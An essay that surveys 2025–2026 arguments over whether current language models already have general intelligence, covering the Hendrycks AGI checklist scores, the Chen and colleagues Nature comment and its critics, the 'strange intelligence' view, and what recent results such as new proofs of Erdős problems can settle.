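Müller and Cannon started from an adult human and asked what a far more intelligent mind could do. Since 2025, other researchers have used the same example to ask whether existing language models are generally intelligent.

### A checklist from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call a machine an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities match or exceed those of a well-educated adult in range and proficiency. They regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence, so they turned to psychology to find out what it consists of. They drew on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and each of these into narrower ones. The theory grew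 out of more than a century of factor analysis, the method Sternberg used. Drawing on psychology was unusual for AI researchers, who, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes, had argued about general intelligence largely without reference to what psychologists had written about it.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and gave each of them 10 per cent of the total. They then scored two of OpenAI's language models:

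| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

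A total of 100 per cent would mean AGI. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. Graders can also rephrase the questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

The most striking result is the zero for storing new memories. One task is to summarise the end of a draft novel that the user showed the model the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues think that developers hide this weakness by letting models keep very long documents in working memory, which takes a lot of computation and fails when a job depends on weeks of experience.

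They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same ten scores in a way that stops strong abilities from making up for weak ones. A simple way to do this, for illustration, is to write each score as a fraction of full marks, multiply the ten fractions together and take the tenth root. GPT-5 then gets 0, because it scores 0 for storing memories. If that score rose to a tenth of full marks, the ordinary total would go from 57 to 58 per cent, but the new one would go from 0 to about 49. Someone has to choose how to combine the scores, much as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine.

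The checklist turns what a typical educated adult can do into ten necessary conditions, and we don't judge people so strictly. A deaf professor would lose most of the marks for hearing and speech, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are setting a level for machines to reach, not the minimum for having any general intelligence. They say that a score of 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person, not just anyone with a degree.

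In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now well behind the best models. Even an up-to-date score would not show how dangerous a model is. The paper lists several kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic and one that could attack power grids.

### Enough breadth and enough depth

In February 2026, four researchers in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego took a looser approach and reached the bolder conclusion that AI already has human-level intelligence. They made the argument in a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

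They begin with a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. But they don't stipulate a definition of their own. In a passage that a reader quotes on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, they say they will work from real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". In an extract in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that we can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums.

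What humans have and the calculator lacks, on their account, is sufficient breadth and depth. Johnson, writing for the university, explains that breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and that depth means doing well in them. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
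2. Clear cases show that general intelligence takes enough breadth and depth, and that it doesn't take much else.
3. Current language models have shown as much breadth and depth as we ask of people, or more.
4. The best explanation is that the models have general intelligence too.

The evidence for the third step comes in three tiers. The lowest, which Chen and three colleagues call the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at the same university had found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues said that the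 best models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly every human from general intelligence.

They spend much of their case rejecting other conditions for intelligence. No human is all-knowing or infallible, so a machine doesn't have to be either. Models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories. An alien who talked to us by radio would be intelligent even without a human brain or a body we could see. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is "just as good a chess player" as one who took a year. They thereby reject Chollet's approach, under which the faster learner is more intelligent.

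We can use an example to test a definition, to judge other cases by how closely they resemble it, or to pick out something whose nature we have yet to discover. Chen and colleagues disagree with their critics about all three uses.

### Do the examples fit the definition?

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, thought that Chen and colleagues change their standard during the argument. Their informal definition measures a system by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human cognitive tasks involve moving about and handling things, Chen and colleagues accuse them of a bias towards humans. Story allowed that a disembodied alien might be intelligent, but thought it would lack general intelligence under that informal definition, because it couldn't do some of the things humans do.

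One could reply that motor control isn't a cognitive ability. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it for this reason, saying they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its limbs and sensors. One could also use the alien example to correct the informal definition, as philosophers used Gettier's cases to correct the old definition of knowledge. Both replies are reasonable, but someone still has to specify which tasks are cognitive.

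A definition of intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks is circular if we can identify those tasks only by asking which ones require intelligence. A list like the one Hendrycks and colleagues drew up avoids this problem, but only because someone chose what to put on it. A reader of Leiter Reports objected that the definition is too broad. That objection is harder to answer, because a lookup table could do any task that a person does through a keyboard.

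Kenny Easwaran, also on Daily Nous, questioned the argument's central example. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and think Turing would have agreed. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computer, one that can do whatever any other computer can do if given that computer's description, but Easwaran finds it unclear whether Turing thought human intelligence was universal in a similar way. Turing's 1950 paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title.

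The argument doesn't depend much on what Turing believed. Chen's summary, which Johnson quotes, is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". This could be true even if nobody has general intelligence in any strong sense. But it requires human intelligence to be one thing that a machine could have or lack. *Turing cycles*, a blog post from the same week, argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean superintelligence.

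Writers also differ on which humans to compare the models with. Chen and colleagues compare them with individuals, none of whom can do everything. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a scale from Google DeepMind that compares them with people who have the relevant skills, since employers don't hire at random. A model counts as "competent AGI" when it does as well as the median person in that group across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Even the 2025 version of the scale put current models one step lower, at "emerging AGI". The choice of comparison matters because a model could easily know more law than a typical adult but less than a typical lawyer.

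### Could something without goals be intelligent?

Will Conner, another reader of Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply what it knows in new domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. By that standard, a model that waits to be given a task would not be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user asks. They reply that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but not for intelligence. They give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately when consulted and otherwise does nothing.

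The oracle is a weak example for this purpose. Nobody learned the word "intelligent" from oracles, so people who think agency is necessary can deny that an oracle without goals would be intelligent. A reader of Leiter Reports makes roughly this reply, adding that the real oracle was thought to have divine purposes and chose to wait for questions. The same reader argues that generality requires goals, because in a truly new situation nobody has said what the task is and the system must decide what is worth doing. On this view, a system that can't do so is a very versatile tool, and any general intelligence belongs to the person using it.

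Another reader replied that models already set subgoals, keep track of them and return to an earlier one when they reach a dead end. Researchers have also built agents that invent their own goals. This reader thought companies avoid selling such systems because they would be unpredictable and unsafe. The reply shows that language models could have more agency than they do, but not that the ones on sale have enough, because their subgoals usually serve a task somebody else has set.

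The example of an adult human can't settle this dispute, because adults have both broad abilities and goals of their own. A machine with only the abilities resembles them in one way but not the other. If a woman solved every problem her employer gave her but never chose one herself, most people would call her passive, not stupid. She is not an exact parallel to an oracle, though, because she would still want things.

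*Six misconceptions about large language models* argues that people who say models are already AGI confuse competence with agency, and that people who say models understand nothing make the opposite mistake. The first criticism doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues, because they argue that the models are competent and explicitly don't rely on agency.

If Chen and colleagues are right about the oracle, a thing can be intelligent without being an optimiser, in the sense of steering events towards some outcome. The oracle arguably optimises the accuracy of its answers, but only when somebody asks, and it does nothing about what happens afterwards. The paperclip maximiser would also count as intelligent if it has the broad abilities described in the story. Its single fixed goal wouldn't disqualify it, because Chen and colleagues don't require an intelligent system to have goals, let alone to question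 them. So the oracle and the maximiser could be equally intelligent, even though only the maximiser would harm people without being told to.

Conner also objected to what the comment says about bodies. As he understands the case for embodiment, general intelligence requires receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, and nobody claims that flesh itself is special. Stephen Hawking, whom Chen and colleagues cite because he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, had a body and plans of his own. This is a fair criticism of the example, but feedback doesn't have to come through a body. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

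### Does it matter how the answers are produced?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin posted the same objection on both blogs. He says no one would call the lookup table intelligent, and concludes that behaviour can't define intelligence. In his view, we understand the word from what we do ourselves, and we apply it to others when we have good reason to believe they are doing something similar, not just getting the same results.

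Maudlin compares this with buying fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. It would not be enough if you learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit and that some of it might be in this shop. Similarly, we know that other people have human brains and grew up as we did, and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. He argues that taking this into account is not bias, because an inference to the best explanation should use all the evidence.

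Maudlin is right that origin and mechanism are evidence. He treats the adult human as a sample whose hidden nature matters, as it does with a sample of gold. But we don't know what that nature is. Maudlin says that we don't understand how our brains produce intelligence, so we can't yet check whether a language model does something similar enough. Another reader asked whether excellent results alone could ever persuade him that a system is intelligent. He said no, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be bigger than the visible universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

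Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, makes a related argument. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so when somebody behaves intelligently, we have no explanation besides intelligence. We do know how language models work, because people designed them to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. On this view, showing that a machine had general intelligence would require evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it does.

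That standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person says in terms of cells and chemicals, we would still call the person intelligent. Vannacci could answer that humans are where we got the concept, but that would exempt only humans. An intelligent alien would still stop counting as intelligent once we understood its biology. The known mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text doesn't tell us how it proves a theorem, just as knowing that natural selection favours survival doesn't tell us how people do algebra. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

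Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer more direct evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describing a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final verdicts often agreed, but the reasons differed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident answer. The study illustrates well how matching outputs can come from different processes. But the difference also shows in behaviour, because anyone could see the models' overconfidence by asking harder questions.

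The same three writers accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and appeal to Legg and Hutter's older definition, which measures success across a wide range of environments. That definition supports their claim that success on particular tests isn't enough, but not their claim that mechanism matters, since Legg and Hutter were willing to call a gigantic lookup table intelligent if it succeeded widely enough.

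Looking inside the models is a more promising way to settle the matter. One reader of Leiter Reports pointed to studies suggesting that language models sometimes plan before they answer, and that they have internal circuits for picking up a new pattern from a few examples. Someone who shares Maudlin's view ought to find such studies more persuasive than another high test score, because the lookup table doesn't plan or have such circuits.

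### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence so defined can be measured on a single scale without arbitrary choices. They say there is no correct way to sort and weight all the possible goals and environments, so if one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

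Comparing everything with humans doesn't solve the problem. Humans fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea or interstellar space. They can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. On this view, blaming a chess program for not finding its way to city hall is a little like a dolphin blaming humans for being bad at echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, but they object to defining generality by the tasks humans happen to care about.

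They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it differs. A strange intelligence can do something hard brilliantly and then make a mistake no child would make. Computer programs that identify pictures, for example, can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone changes the image in ways people can't see. Critics have treated such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that are invisible to us. Optical illusions fool humans too, and nobody takes this as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

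A single bizarre failure or outstanding success therefore doesn't settle whether a system has general intelligence. The point about successes weakens the *Nature* comment, in which Chen and colleagues say that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence than we have for the models. That is true, but we can infer a lot from a little evidence about a person because people who have one ability tend to have others. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also remember what you told her yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so we can infer less from a medal about a model's other abilities. To show that a model's abilities are broad, we have to test many of them, one at a time if necessary.

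Chilson and Schwitzgebel also take up a warning by the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. A machine could be far better than us at science and strategy while failing at something simple, and people waiting for it to pass every human test might not notice its abilities. The paperclip maximiser would be an extreme case of strange intelligence, with great abilities and an aim that no human shares.

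How people read the evidence depends partly on what they already believe about intelligence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish two outlooks. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many kinds, each tied to its own setting, with no common measure. When larger models do better on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on those tests. When a model fails at something easy, realists expect more data or better engineering to fix it, while pluralists suspect a deeper mismatch. Realists worry most about superintelligence, and pluralists about various dangers in different areas.

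Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If any way of coping with one's surroundings counts as intelligence, every species that has survived is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer explains anything. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, may then be more useful to study. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by applying one definition to everything while refusing to rank the results. Their position seems better, because with a single definition they can say that a calculator is narrower than a person without deciding whether a person is more intelligent than a language model.

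### What new results can answer

Most of this argument took place early in 2026, and models have improved a lot since. In June, Nautilus (2026) reported that an amateur called Liam Price had used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that the model had supplied the main idea. Language models had solved many other decades-old problems in recent months. Models working as agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

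These results answer several critics. One reader of Leiter Reports had written that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. That is no longer true of the best models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had said that models struggle with long tasks, and that the models' solutions to Erdős problems mostly recombined known techniques. The claim about recombination is hard to reconcile with a solution whose main idea came from the model. The common complaint that companies train models on the test questions also does not apply to new proofs, because no one can train a model on an answer that nobody has found.

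But mathematics is only one part of general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better test scores don't show that a system meets all the structural requirements, because the available tests don't cover them all. Memory is still a good example. When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus answered that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. The consultancy Forrester agreed that Astra was AGI by Forrester's own definition, but called it "just barely competent", partly because Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. Better systems could remove that objection, and it would be easy to check whether they had.

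Other objections would stand whatever results models produced. If intelligence depends on the mechanism that produces the output, as Maudlin and Vannacci think, a better proof wouldn't establish it. If an intelligent being must choose its own goals, a model that solves every problem people give it still falls short. Story objects that Chen and colleagues use their terms inconsistently, which doesn't depend on what machines can do. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that a machine would have to reproduce. It answers test scores by citing audits that found faults in the tests. That is a reasonable reply to a score, but not to a new proof that mathematicians have checked. A defender of this view could still say that proving theorems isn't general intelligence, though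 each new ability makes it harder to say what a machine with general intelligence could do that current models can't.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much the verdict depends on the definition. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six approaches using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

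| What the approach looks at | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of ability, as on Google DeepMind's scale | No |
| A profile of human mental abilities, as in the checklist | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills, as in Chollet's work | No |
| Ability to replace human workers | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because "AGI" has no useful meaning | Refuses to answer |

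He did the scoring himself, and nobody else has yet repeated it. Some of it is also out of date, because his evidence about learning new skills included the best score in the 2025 ARC contest, which the 2026 winner far surpassed. A higher score could change the answer in that row, but we can't use scores to decide which row is the right one to use.

Aguilera Briones adds that the people who choose the definition often gain from the answer. A company that announces AGI may raise more money, and a law or contract that mentions AGI may take effect when somebody declares that AGI has arrived. He would therefore ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who checks whether a system meets it and who may change it. These are sensible questions about a definition that a government plans to use, though a company's definition could still be a good one.
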